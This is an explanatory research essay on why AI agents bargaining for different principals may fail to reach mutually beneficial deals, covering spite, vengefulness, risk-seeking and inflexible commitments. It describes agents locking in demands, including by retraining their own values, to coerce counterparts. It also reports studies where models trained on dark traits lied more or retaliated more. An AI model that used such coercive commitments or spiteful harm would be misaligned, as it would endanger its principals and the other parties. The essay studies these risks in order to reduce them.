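# Conflict-prone preferences and inflexible commitments in bargaining between advanced AI systems

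## Why would agents that could both gain from a deal fail to make one?

An AI agent can negotiate on behalf of a person, a company or a government, which economists call the agent's principal. Two agents with different principals may miss a deal that would have left both sides better off, with results ranging from a lost sale to a war. Economists and political scientists have long studied this failure between people and between states, and AI safety researchers now ask whether very capable AI systems would avoid it. They worry in particular about preferences that make conflict seem tolerable or attractive, and about commitments that an agent can't adapt when they clash with someone else's.

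Suppose two companies jointly own a data centre with 100 units of computing power, and each sends an AI agent to negotiate its share. If the agents, A and B, can't agree, the companies fight over the machines in court and by sabotage. The fight destroys 60 units, and each company has an even chance of taking the remaining 40, so each agent expects 20 units from conflict. If the agents care only about their expected number of units, any split that gives each of them between 20 and 80 is better for both than fighting. These splits make up the bargaining range, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. The disagreement outcome is what the parties get without a deal, which may be open conflict, as here, or just walking away.

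Bargaining here covers much more than haggling over prices. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, included wage talks, tariffs, out-of-court settlements and the threat of massive retaliation. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, adds algorithmic trading, diplomacy between national AI projects and the division of computing power. DiGiovanni wrote it for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that has produced much of the theory on conflict between AI systems. In all these cases, several deals would benefit everyone, but the parties disagree about which is best. Schelling saw that this problem has no obvious solution because, whichever of these deals is proposed, at least one side would accept less rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows it.

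### The puzzle of costly conflict

A conflict is costly if it leaves every agent worse off than some other outcome they could have had. For the political scientist James Fearon, the central puzzle about war is why states fight when such an outcome exists. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) models a war that state A wins with probability $p$, and in which the two sides lose $c_A$ and $c_B$ by fighting, measured as shares of the prize. A then prefers any share above $p - c_A$ to war, and B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than $p + c_B$. The range between these limits is $c_A + c_B$ wide, so more destructive conflicts leave more deals that both sides prefer to fighting. In the data centre dispute, the odds are even and each side loses 30 units on average, so both prefer any deal that gives each of them between 20 and 80 units.

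Showing that each side expected to gain from a war therefore doesn't explain it, because both would have gained more from the same division without the fighting. Fearon's result assumes only that the prize is divisible and that the parties don't enjoy fighting or like gambling for its own sake. He considered these assumptions mild for states. It is less clear whether they hold for AI systems, since what an AI system values depends on how its developers trained it.

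Fearon accepted two main answers to the puzzle, private information and the inability to commit to a deal, and was more doubtful about a third, indivisible prizes. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, applied these answers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, and added miscoordination. They believe their list is complete for agents that maximise expected utility, apart from a few implausible cases, though their argument is informal. The list doesn't cover agents that reason badly, or leaders who start wars and leave others to suffer the consequences. Fearon thought the case of such leaders was important but set it aside.

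### Private information

Each side in a dispute usually knows things about itself that the other doesn't, such as how strong its legal case is or how much it minds a fight. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B has a secret advantage that would make it certain to win the 40 units left after a fight. A gets to make one final offer, and we assume that an agent accepts if it is indifferent. If A offers 40 units and keeps 60, B accepts with or without the advantage. If A offers 20 and keeps 80, B accepts if it lacks the advantage, but otherwise it fights and wins, and A gets nothing. The lower offer is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 units to A on average, compared with 60 for the safe one. So A makes the lower offer, and one time in ten the agents fight when an even split would have given both of them more.

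B can't solve this by announcing its advantage, because it would announce the same thing if it had none. Fearon proved that in his model, free announcements change neither A's demand nor the risk of war, provided A doesn't choose its demand at random. Costly signals, such as mobilising troops, do carry information, because a weaker party wouldn't dare to send them. But they often deter the weaker party by creating a real risk of war.

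Japan and Russia went to war in 1904 after failing to make a deal that could have benefited both. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. Fearon argues that Japan's estimate rested on much better intelligence, but that Japan couldn't use it to win concessions. The Russians had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japanese forces, and revealing the plan of attack would have spoiled it. He notes that economists also attribute costly lawsuits to what each side privately knows about its case.

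Overconfidence on both sides can shrink the bargaining range or eliminate it. If A and B each feel sure of winning the 40 surviving units, neither accepts less than 40, and the range shrinks from 20–80 to 40–60. In Fearon's example, two parties contest $100 and a fight costs each of them only $20. If both are certain of winning, each demands at least $80, so no deal is acceptable to both.

General progress in AI may not prevent these bargaining failures, because they come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail. A 2017 experiment cited in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) is consistent with this. An agent that had learned to negotiate under incomplete information, by trial and error for reward, failed to reach agreement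 with humans more often than a model that merely imitated people. The comparison doesn't show that hidden information caused the difference.

### Inability to commit to peace

Agents that know everything about each other may still fight if one of them can't bind itself to keep a deal. Suppose the data centre dispute lasts three years, with 100 units to divide each year, and A makes the offers. A fight in the first year destroys 60 of that year's units, and the winner takes the remaining 40 and all the units in the next two years. Each agent has an even chance of winning in the first year, but A would be certain to win from the second year on.

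If B fights now, it expects 20 + 50 + 50 = 120 units. If B keeps the peace, A can give it at most 100 units this year, and after that A has no reason to give it anything. So B fights, and A also expects only 120 units, although a peaceful split of 50 units a year for each side would have given each of them 150. A would be willing to promise that split, but B has no reason to believe A would keep the promise.

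In Fearon's account of preventive war, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it never expects the rising side to attack. German leaders in 1914 had this worry about the growth of Russian power, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans. A large advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

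Indivisible prizes are mostly a commitment problem too. If the data centre were a single machine that only one company could use, the agents could draw lots for it, and each would expect 50 units instead of the 20 it would expect from a fight. But the loser of the draw would hold nothing and could still expect 20 from fighting, so the lottery prevents a fight only if both agents can bind themselves to honour the result. Powell (2006) concluded for similar reasons that indivisibility isn't a separate explanation of war. Fearon objected to the explanation on more practical grounds, because parties can usually pay each other, take turns or bring in other issues.

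### Miscoordination

Even if the agents know each other's strength and can make any promise binding, they still have to settle on the same deal. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, and before the talks each agent can either bind itself to demand 60 or stay flexible. Two flexible agents split the units evenly, and a flexible agent that meets a bound one takes the remaining 40. Two bound agents demand 120 units between them, so they fight and expect 20 each.

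If A thinks that B will bind itself with probability $q$, binding is worth $60(1-q) + 20q$ to A, and staying flexible is worth $50(1-q) + 40q$. Binding is better for A whenever $q$ is below one third. B may reason in the same way and also bind itself, in which case the two end up in conflict even though each made a sensible bet. They have then made incompatible commitments, which means that the demands they are bound to can't all be met.

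In 1956, Schelling described how binding commitments could prevent a deal. He imagined people who treat a certain oath as absolutely binding and who bargain by post. The oath takes effect when the writer signs, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. If two letters cross, neither writer can back down and there is no sale. Mismatched bargaining rules can also prevent a deal. In an example from *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), a seller's agent offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent walks away after two, so they never reach a price that would have suited both.

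In a bargaining problem, each side prefers a different deal, and once both have committed to their positions, it is too late to talk. Fearon doubted that a coordination problem alone could cause a war, and thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to talk their way to the better outcome, but he was discussing a game in which both sides like the same outcome best.

### What better disclosure and commitment could repair

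AI systems might become much better than people at proving facts about themselves. Clifton and colleagues suggest that an agent could let its counterpart inspect a copy of it, or that two agents could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Such binding promises would end the three-year dispute above, since A could commit to handing over 50 units a year.

Private information can also disappear when agents can prove what they disclose. The strongest have reason to reveal their strength, then the next strongest, until others assume that any agent staying silent is weak. Economists call this unravelling, and it doesn't always happen. Di Giovanni and Clifton describe a country that could prove its army's strength by letting in inspectors, but they would also learn where it is vulnerable to a sneak attack, so the country keeps them out. If its rival thinks a strong army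 is unlikely enough, the two go to war whenever the army is in fact strong.

Their remedy is conditional disclosure. Each agent submits a device, such as a computer program, that reveals the agent's private information only to counterparts whose devices will do the same and will play their part in an agreed outcome. The device punishes any counterpart that submits anything else. Di Giovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can produce, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least what it could expect while the others punish it, including those that waste nothing. In equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its own device alone.

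They wrote in 2023 that current systems had no such abilities, and the abilities could come late. Clifton and colleagues note that AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another, and that an agent that pauses to become more transparent may fall behind its rivals. Partial progress might do harm, because agents whose threats are more credible may make them more often and sometimes have to carry them out.

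Even with perfect disclosure and commitment, agents could still fail to coordinate. The theorem guarantees that peaceful equilibria exist, and the data centre dispute has one for every split in the bargaining range, but the theorem doesn't ensure that the agents choose the same one. In the proof, a device cooperates only with the exact counterpart devices that its designer had in mind. If A and B each submit a device for a 60–40 split in their own favour, each device responds as if the other had cheated. Each agent could try to learn the other's commitment before making its own, but one of them has to commit without knowing what the other will do, and each may rush to commit first (a commitment race).

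### Where the two dispositions fit

The term "conflict-prone preferences" comes from Clifton and colleagues, who use it for preferences that shrink the range of outcomes an agent prefers to conflict. Examples include spite, which means valuing another agent's frustration for its own sake, and a taste for risk. At the extreme, such an agent loses nothing from conflict by its own standards, so Fearon's puzzle does not arise, but Clifton and colleagues think this is unlikely. Milder cases matter because they make all the other causes of conflict worse.

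A small dose of spite in the data centre dispute shows how. Let each agent subtract half a unit from its own score for every unit that the other gets. Conflict is now worth 20 − 10 = 10 to each, and neither accepts a share below 40, so the range shrinks from 20–80 to 40–60. The effect on each cause of conflict is as follows:

| Cause | Without spite | With spite |
|---|---|---|
| Private information: both agents feel sure of winning | Deals from 40 to 60 remain | No deal remains |
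| Inability to commit: what A must credibly promise B over three years | More than 120 units | More than 140 units |
| Miscoordination: B has bound itself to demand 60 | Giving way beats fighting, 40 to 20 | Giving way is worth no more than fighting |

Fearon expected something similar for states, suggesting that private information is harder to overcome when the bargaining range is small.

An inflexible commitment is a binding demand or threat that stays the same when it proves incompatible with another party's. It is a form of miscoordination and doesn't require a hostile preference. The agents that bound themselves to 60 units, for example, cared only about their own share. But an outside observer can find it hard to distinguish inflexible commitments from hostile preferences. Clifton and colleagues describe an unforgiving agent, which would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than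 accept any settlement but its favourite. Two such agents with different favourites act as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit.

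## What makes a preference conflict-prone?

Conflict-prone preferences lead an agent to turn down deals that it would otherwise have preferred to conflict. In the data centre dispute, stronger ones raise the minimum share of the 100 units that an agent would accept instead of fighting. An agent that cares only about its expected number of units accepts anything above 20. Ambition alone doesn't raise this minimum, because an agent that hopes for 90 units may still prefer 21 to a fight.

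Several different preferences raise the risk of conflict. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) describe general spite, vengefulness and spite towards particular groups, and mention risk-seeking and an excessive concern for honour or status as other candidates. Clifton and colleagues also include unforgivingness.

### General spite

Macé and colleagues call an agent spiteful even if it values others' frustration only under some conditions. General spite is directed at everyone. It overlaps with sadism, but a spiteful agent needn't want anyone to suffer. For example, it may be content to see a rival's machines stand idle.

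To generalise the earlier example, let an agent subtract $a$ units from its own score, instead of half a unit, for every unit that its counterpart gets. A deal that gives it $x$ units is then worth $x - a(100 - x)$. A fight leaves each agent with 20 units on average, so it is worth $20 - 20a$. The agent is indifferent between the two when its share is

$$x_{\min} = \frac{20 + 80a}{1 + a}$$

| Spite weight $a$ | Least acceptable share | Deals left if both agents have this weight | What an agent loses, by its own score, if it fights instead of splitting evenly |
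|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 to 80 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 to 60 | 15 |
| 1 | 50 | Only the even split, which is worth no more than a fight | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | None | Nothing: it gains 30 |

A spiteful agent loses less from a fight because the harm to its counterpart offsets some of its own losses. It also finds victory more attractive. If winning a fight yields 40 units and leaves the loser with nothing, an agent with a weight of 0.5 values that as highly as a peaceful 60–40 split in its favour. Because it has less to lose from a fight, such an agent may also be more willing to lock in a high demand.

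Under this formula, the agent accepts a deal only if its own gain over fighting is at least $a$ times its counterpart's gain. If the two agents have different weights, they can both gain from a deal only when the product of the weights is below 1. An agent with a weight of 2 could make a deal with one whose weight is 0.4, but not with one whose weight is 0.6. Once the product exceeds 1, making the fight more destructive doesn't make a deal possible, although it can between agents without spite.

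### Vengefulness, group spite and unforgivingness

A vengeful agent's spite depends on what its counterpart has done. Suppose B's spite weight rises from zero to 0.5 when it concludes, rightly or wrongly, that A has sabotaged its cooling system. Before the incident, B would have accepted an offer of 30 units, since a fight would bring it only 20. Afterwards, the same offer is worth 30 − 0.5 × 70 = −5 to B and a fight is worth 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 10, so B refuses. It would refuse at any weight above 0.2. If A is also vengeful and sees B's refusal as a wrong, A's weight rises too, and a single misunderstanding shrinks the bargaining range from both ends.

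With group spite, the weight depends on who the counterpart is. B might accept 30 units from most agents but fight over the same offer from an agent working for a particular company. Macé and colleagues think people rarely want to seriously harm others in general, but that hostility towards outsiders is more common and has played a large part in genocides and war crimes.

An unforgiving agent rejects every settlement but its favourite, though it may take no pleasure in its counterpart's losses. If A accepts nothing but 60 units and B has no spite, B can give in and keep 40. Vengeful agents are easier to satisfy than unforgiving ones, at least in this model. After the supposed sabotage, a vengeful B would still accept any settlement that gives it more than 40 units.

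### Risk-seeking and status

Suppose a risk-seeking agent values units by their square, so that 40 units are worth four times as much to it as 20. A fight gives it an even chance of 40 units or nothing, which is worth (1,600 + 0) / 2 = 800 on average. A guaranteed share of about 28 units is worth the same, since 28.3 squared is about 800. The agent's least acceptable share therefore rises from 20 to about 28. If both agents value units this way, the range shrinks to 28–72.

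A spiteful agent might hold out for more than 40 units, but a risk-seeking one won't, however much it likes to gamble, because it can't get more than that from a fight. Two risk-seeking agents could also draw lots for all 100 units. Both would prefer this to a fight, and even to a guaranteed 50, if they could trust the loser to honour the result.

Concern for status can make a poor deal feel worse than its material value. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, and each values fighting at 20 units. An agent that sees no shame in fighting, but regards any share below half as a humiliation equivalent to losing 15 units, needs at least 35 units to accept a deal. If the humiliation counts for more than 30 units, the agent accepts nothing less than half, and two such agents can agree only on an even split.

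Status and spite may be hard to separate in practice. *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* examines people who reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Two brain regions involved in reward were larger in people the researchers classed as spiteful than in people who seemed to be enforcing a norm. The researchers speculate that the spiteful players saw the game as a contest over rank and rejected low offers to avoid accepting a lower one.

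### When conflict costs the agent nothing

A conflict-prone preference usually reduces what an agent loses by fighting but doesn't eliminate the loss. For example, two agents with spite weights of 0.5 would each still prefer an even split to a fight. If they fight anyway, better ways to prove facts or make promises might have let them reach a deal.

By contrast, when one agent is purely spiteful and the other has no spite, there is no deal that both prefer to fighting. The spiteful agent wants only to minimise its counterpart's share, so it gains from a deal only if the counterpart gets fewer than 20 units, which the counterpart won't accept. The same happens with two agents whose weights are both 2, since whatever the split, at least one of them would rather fight. Proof of strength and binding promises can't help in these cases because no deal is better for both agents, even though the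 two companies would lose 60 units between them in a fight.

### Spite and punishment meant to deter

An agent can accept a loss to harm another without being spiteful. It may fight over a low offer today to get better offers later. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, distinguish spite, where harm is the goal, from punishment, where harm is a means of changing someone's future behaviour. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on the dangers of cruel or callous people in power, instead cites a definition of spite as behaviour that harms others at a loss to the actor, which would include accepting a loss to deter someone.

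The motive for punishing matters because it determines when the harm stops. An agent that punishes only to deter has no reason to continue once punishment can't change anyone's behaviour, but a spiteful agent does. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, so training away all willingness to fight wouldn't be a good solution.

Experiments on apes and monkeys illustrate the distinction. In *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) let captive chimpanzees knock food out of another chimpanzee's reach by collapsing the sliding table it lay on, as described in Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed*. When a neighbour stole the food by pulling the table away, the victim collapsed the table about half the time. Merely having to watch others eat didn't lead chimpanzees to collapse it.

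Capuchin monkeys behaved differently in an experiment by Kristin Leimgruber, Alexandra Rosati and Laurie Santos, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Capuchin monkeys punish those who have more* (2016). The monkeys punished a partner that had gained food whether or not the partner had meant to take it. According to the Yale Alumni Magazine, they pulled a rope to spill the partner's cereal even when human experimenters had given the partner the food. They punished only when this made the partner worse off, so frustration doesn't explain the behaviour, but a dislike of inequality might, as the researchers acknowledge. To rule that out, researchers would have to test whether a capuchin also spills the food of a partner that has less than it does.

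Watson and colleagues read the chimpanzee result as punishment, but it leaves open whether retaliation against a thief is an attempt to prevent more thefts or comes from a desire for revenge. Revenge for its own sake counts as a kind of spite under the definition that Macé and colleagues use, although the title of the chimpanzee paper suggests otherwise.

### How spiteful are people?

Spite weights allow comparisons between experiments on people. Watson and colleagues let 346 online participants give up points to change an anonymous partner's score, with each point given up adding or removing three. Giving up points to lower a partner's score makes sense only for someone with a spite weight above one third. About 8 percent did so, while 66 percent gave up points to raise their partner's score. Based on earlier experiments, the researchers had predicted that between 10 and 40 percent would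 be spiteful. Many of those experiments had only let people harm someone or do nothing, which may have inflated their measures of spite.

When an agent loses nothing by harming others, even a tiny spite weight is enough to make it do so. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, gave people repeated chances to harm strangers secretly and at no cost to themselves. Most either did no harm or did as much as they could. In the simple model above, anyone with a spite weight above zero would do the maximum, so the experiment indicates how common spite is more than how strong it is.

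People seem more willing to sacrifice something to harm others when they have a particular person in mind. *What is malevolence?* reports on a survey of more than 37,000 people, 21 percent of whom agreed that they would take a punch if someone they disliked got two. Someone would accept that trade only if they valued harming the other person more than half as much as avoiding the same harm themselves, though respondents risked nothing by agreeing. In another survey, about 12 percent of respondents in 2021 said they take revenge when they suffer a serious wrong.

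Human revenge also goes beyond what deterrence requires. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Joshua Jackson and two co-authors, which found that people base the severity of a punishment more on the original offence than on the punishment's effect on future harm. In economic games, people take revenge on partners they know they won't meet again. Macé and colleagues suggest that vengefulness may have evolved as a deterrent and then spread to situations where it deters no one, or that it may have had other causes from the start.

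### What would tell the motives apart?

Suppose B refuses an offer of 30 units and fights. It may be spiteful, want to discourage low offers in future, or expect to win. Its behaviour is the same in all three cases. To tell spite from deterrence, we need a situation in which harming others can't deter anyone.

In an experiment by Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), reported in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, 111 men played a series of one-off games in which they could entrust money to another player, the trustee. The entrusted sum grew, and the trustee could return up to half of it or nothing. The men could then spend their own money to cut the trustee's earnings by twice what they spent. In some games the trustee would find out about the punishment, and in others he never would, because his earnings also varied for other reasons, which hid it.

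Many participants punished in secret, and they spent more on punishing trustees who had returned nothing. They spent less when a computer had chosen the return, so general spite and a dislike of inequality can't fully explain the secret punishment. But they punished more often and more heavily when the trustee would find out, which suggests that they also wanted to send a message. Participants who reported wanting to deter tended to behave that way, but reports of wanting retribution didn't match behaviour, so asking participants about their motives would have revealed only some of them.

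Researchers disagree about how much of human punishment is revenge. *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* cites evidence that people's satisfaction with a punishment depends on its effect on the offender, which is hard to explain if they want only retribution. In *The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children*, retribution added about half a coin to what children spent on punishing an unfair player, and the prospect of preventing further unfairness added more than one coin. *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality* (Marczyk, 2017) found that people mainly punish those who make others worse off, and don't reliably punish someone just for ending up with more. On that evidence, people are more like the chimpanzees than the capuchins in whom they punish.

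A similar test could work for AI agents. After A makes a low offer, B can secretly give up 2 of its own units to destroy 10 of A's. The two will never deal with each other again, and A will blame a hardware fault, so B can't deter A by doing this. B still has a reason to do it if its spite weight is above 0.2. If B also harms a counterpart that has done nothing wrong, its spite is general and not just a desire for revenge. Varying the company that the counterpart works for would reveal group spite.

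The test is less clear if other agents can inspect B's policy in advance. Even secret punishment can then deter them, because they know they would lose the units whether or not they noticed. Macé and colleagues think it might in principle be good for AI systems to follow through on punishments for such reasons, but hard to train in practice. They also suggest examining the reasoning behind a system's punishments, though in people, at least, stated reasons are a poor guide to retribution.

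Some harmful behaviour may have no coherent motive. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports on a game in which language-model agents could contribute to a common pool and pay to punish one another. The models were small by current standards, at 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Agents that contributed more received more punishment, and agents hardly ever retaliated in the next round. The option to punish raised human contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered the agents' contributions. This pattern fits neither deterrence nor revenge, and confusion about the game seems a likelier explanation than spite.

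### Does spite come with other malevolent traits?

Spiteful people tend to have other unpleasant traits too. Psychologists describe a "dark factor" behind these traits, which is a general tendency to pursue one's own interests while ignoring, accepting or even seeking harm to others, along with beliefs that justify doing so. The University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'* describes surveys of more than 2,500 people on nine such traits, including spitefulness, sadism and psychopathy. Hilbig and colleagues concluded that the factor alone can represent the social preferences found in all these traits.

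The same factor may connect spite with a taste for risk. In *The Dark Factor of Personality and Risk-Taking*, Tiwari, Moshagen and colleagues (2021) found that people who scored higher on the factor also tended to report taking more risks, although the relationship wasn't always statistically significant. Some of the clustering is a matter of definition, however, because psychologists class a trait as dark when it goes with harm to others, so any two dark traits share that link to harm.

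If the traits also cluster in AI systems, a test for callousness could help predict spite, and training that encouraged one dark trait could produce the others too. CLR's *A case for model persona research* treats human patterns as a good starting point because language models learn from human writing, but it acknowledges that far more capable systems might have characters unlike any human's.

Some evidence suggests that personality traits cluster in language models. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, fine-tuned seven models on answers to personality questionnaires. After training on just 36 answers typical of a manipulative person, the models' average score for manipulativeness on a different questionnaire rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 5. Their average scores also rose for psychopathy, from 2.2 to 3.9, and for narcissism, from 2.7 to 3.6.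 However, the models may simply have learned to play a villain, with the traits that human authors usually give one.

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, found more separation between exploitation, aggression and deception when they amplified patterns of internal activity in a single model, Llama 3.3 70B. The model became more willing to exploit others, and its willingness to retaliate for a public insult rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but it became no more willing to deceive. One pattern increased exploitation without affecting aggression, while another increased aggression and callousness. In the questionnaire experiment, by contrast, the models trained on dark traits lied more often.

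Both experiments used questionnaires and imagined situations, and neither tested whether a model would accept a loss to harm a counterpart in a negotiation, so they provide only indirect evidence about spite. Still, the second result is a reason not to rely on clustering, because a developer who found that a model like this one had become no more deceptive couldn't conclude that it had become no more inclined to retaliate.

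## What makes a commitment inflexible, and why would an agent make one?

A bargainer can sometimes win concessions by giving up its own options. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this, so just refusing to go higher isn't convincing. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, so he would rather walk away. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale then does best to accept.

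In the data centre dispute, an agent that can't accept less than 60 units leaves its counterpart a choice between 40 units and a fight worth 20. Intelligence doesn't protect the counterpart from this tactic and may even be a handicap because, as Schelling observed, a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as stubborn as someone who really is.

### What makes a commitment credible?

The counterpart has to know about the commitment and believe that the agent can't back down or would lose too much by doing so. The house buyer's bet could fail on the second point. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if the third party refuses, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling's remedy is to bet with many people, so that buying them all off costs too much.

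People also commit themselves by staking their reputations on a demand. Union leaders who persuade their members that a $2 wage is achievable may lose their positions if they settle for $1.60. This tactic works only if outsiders can see both the opening demand and the final deal, so secret talks weaken it. The tactic also favours whoever has more negotiations to come. A union that deals with many employers can argue that one concession would badly weaken its position with the others, while an employer with a single plant can't make that argument. An AI system that negotiates with thousands of customers might have a similar advantage over each of them.

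AI agents may also have means of commitment that people lack. DiGiovanni lists several, and counts a change to an agent's values or to its way of making decisions as a commitment. Most have a rough parallel in Schelling's examples:

| Means | How it binds the agent | Human parallel | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions that outsiders can audit | The developer publishes the rules that the agent follows when it bargains | A buyer's representative whose board has set a top price and can't meet again for months | The developer may be able to rewrite the rules |
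| A successor bound to a policy | The agent hands the negotiation to a new system built to follow that policy | An insurance company that takes over a driver's claim and has its own reputation for going to court to protect | The agent may be able to take back control |
| A change to the agent's own values | Further training makes the agent really prefer a fight to a share below 60 | A buyer who moves his business away from the house, so that it really is worth only $16,000 to him | The change may cost as much as it gains |
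| Code that the counterpart can inspect | The agent runs a program that shows what it will accept | A firm that opens its audited accounts | The agent may be running a different program |

The third of these turns an inflexible commitment into a conflict-prone preference, because the agent no longer wants to back down.

Special hardware could help with the problem of swapped programs. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes trusted execution environments, sealed-off parts of a computer that can prove to outsiders what code is running inside them. On one recent generation of Nvidia chips, this protection slows AI models by no more than about 7 percent. However, researchers have extracted secrets from such environments by measuring things like the timing of memory use.

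A counterpart can also know which program an agent is running without knowing what the program will do. If the program is a few lines of code that reject any share below 60, the counterpart can read the commitment in the code. But if the program is a large neural network, the counterpart would need a way to interpret the network's inner workings before it could trust the commitment. DiGiovanni includes this ability among those that AI systems might develop.

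### How can commitments differ in flexibility?

Suppose A commits to demanding 60 units. The commitment is unconditional if A insists on 60 whatever B has done. It is conditional if A's action depends on B's commitments, for example if A will accept 40 when B has already committed to demanding 60. But a conditional commitment can still be aggressive. DiGiovanni describes an agent that demands everything if it can prove that its counterpart would give in, and otherwise insists on at least half and fights if they disagree.

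A commitment can also be partial. A might rule out any share below 50 and decide later how much more to ask for. DiGiovanni suggests that agents may want to make partial commitments early and put off the details until they have learned more or can make more sophisticated commitments. This leaves A some room to adapt, but A and B still can't reach a deal if B has committed to 60.

Commitments vary in how hard they are to revoke. Suppose A and B have both committed to 60, and A would lose the equivalent of 5 units by backing down. A would still back down, because it would get 40 − 5 = 35 units, more than the 20 it expects from a fight. If it would lose more than 20 units by backing down, it would fight. Commitments can also lapse. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) model negotiators whose commitments lapse at random and who can then make new ones. The result is a war of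 attrition, in which each side holds out, hoping the other will give in first, and agreement comes late.

Finally, a commitment may specify what happens in a clash. A could demand 60 but agree to renegotiate if B's demand is incompatible. Without such a provision, and with no way to back down, a clash leads straight to the disagreement outcome.

An inflexible commitment becomes risky when an agent locks in a demand that its counterpart may be unable to meet. Inflexibility does no harm by itself. Two agents that have each committed to demanding exactly 50 units will make a deal, and an agent that commits to refusing anything below 20 gives up nothing, since it expects to get 20 from a fight.

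### The lock-in game

The earlier example of miscoordination, in which each agent could bind itself to demand 60 units, shows why an agent might take that risk. The table gives the results, with A's units first and B's second.

| | B stays flexible | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A locks in 60 | 60, 40 | 20, 20 |

If A locks in, it gains 10 units when B stays flexible and loses 20 when B also locks in. A therefore does better on average by locking in when the chance that B locks in is below one third.

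If each agent could be sure of the other's choice, one would lock in, the other would stay flexible, and neither would want to change. But there are two such equilibria, and each agent prefers the one in which it gets the 60 units. Game theorists call this kind of game chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

The game also has a symmetric equilibrium, in which each agent locks in with probability one third. This makes the other agent indifferent between locking in and not locking in. The agents then clash one time in nine, and each expects about 46.7 units. Both would do better if neither could lock in, because each would then get 50.

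Even this assumes that each agent correctly estimates how likely the other is to lock in. If each puts the other's chance of locking in at 20 percent, both lock in and are certain to fight. DiGiovanni's model is designed not to assume that agents are well calibrated about each other's commitments or that they reach an equilibrium.

Larger demands make clashes more common. If the agents can lock in a demand of $d$ units, where $d$ is between 50 and 80, each gains by doing so when the chance that the other locks in is below $(d - 50)/30$. For a demand of 70, this threshold is two thirds, and in the symmetric equilibrium the agents clash four times in nine. A demand of 80 leaves the counterpart with 20 units, no more than it expects from a fight, so it loses nothing by locking in as well.

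Being hard to reach can be an advantage in this game. Schelling noted that a bargainer who can't receive messages can't be deterred by news of the other side's commitment. If the other side knows this, it also knows that only its own restraint can prevent a clash.

### How spite makes locking in more attractive

Now suppose that both agents have a spite weight of $a$. Locking in against a flexible agent becomes more rewarding, because it also reduces the other's share. It raises the agent's score by $10 + 10a$ instead of 10. Clashing with a locked agent becomes less painful, because giving way would have handed the other 60 units. The loss from locking in falls from 20 to $20 - 40a$. Locking in therefore pays when the chance that the other locks in is below

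$$\frac{1 + a}{3(1 - a)}$$

| Spite weight $a$ | Gain from locking in if the other stays flexible | Loss from locking in if the other locks in | Locking in pays if the other's chance of doing so is below | Clashes in the symmetric equilibrium | Units each agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 1/3 | One time in nine | 46.7 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 12 | 1/2 | One time in four | 42.5 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0 | 1 | Every time | 20 |

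At a spite weight of 0.5, locking in is never worse than staying flexible, and above 0.5 it is better whatever the other agent does. Yet two agents with weights of 0.5 would prefer an even split to a fight. So once agents can lock in their demands, spite can make conflict certain even when there is a range of deals both would accept. The thresholds depend on the numbers in this example, but for any demand between 50 and 80, spite raises the gain from locking in and reduces the loss from a clash.

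If only one agent is spiteful, its spite can work as a commitment. Suppose A has a spite weight above 0.5 and B has none. A will lock in no matter what B does, so if B knows this, it stays flexible and takes 40 units, while A gets 60 without a fight. They could fight if B doesn't know about A's spite or is also that spiteful.

### Do rational bargainers risk a clash?

Economists have studied whether bargainers would take such risks when they can't be sure their commitments will hold. Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of this in 1982, and *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes and extends it. Two bargainers announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns its penalty for backing down, which is either zero or greater than the value of the whole prize, and then chooses whether to back down.

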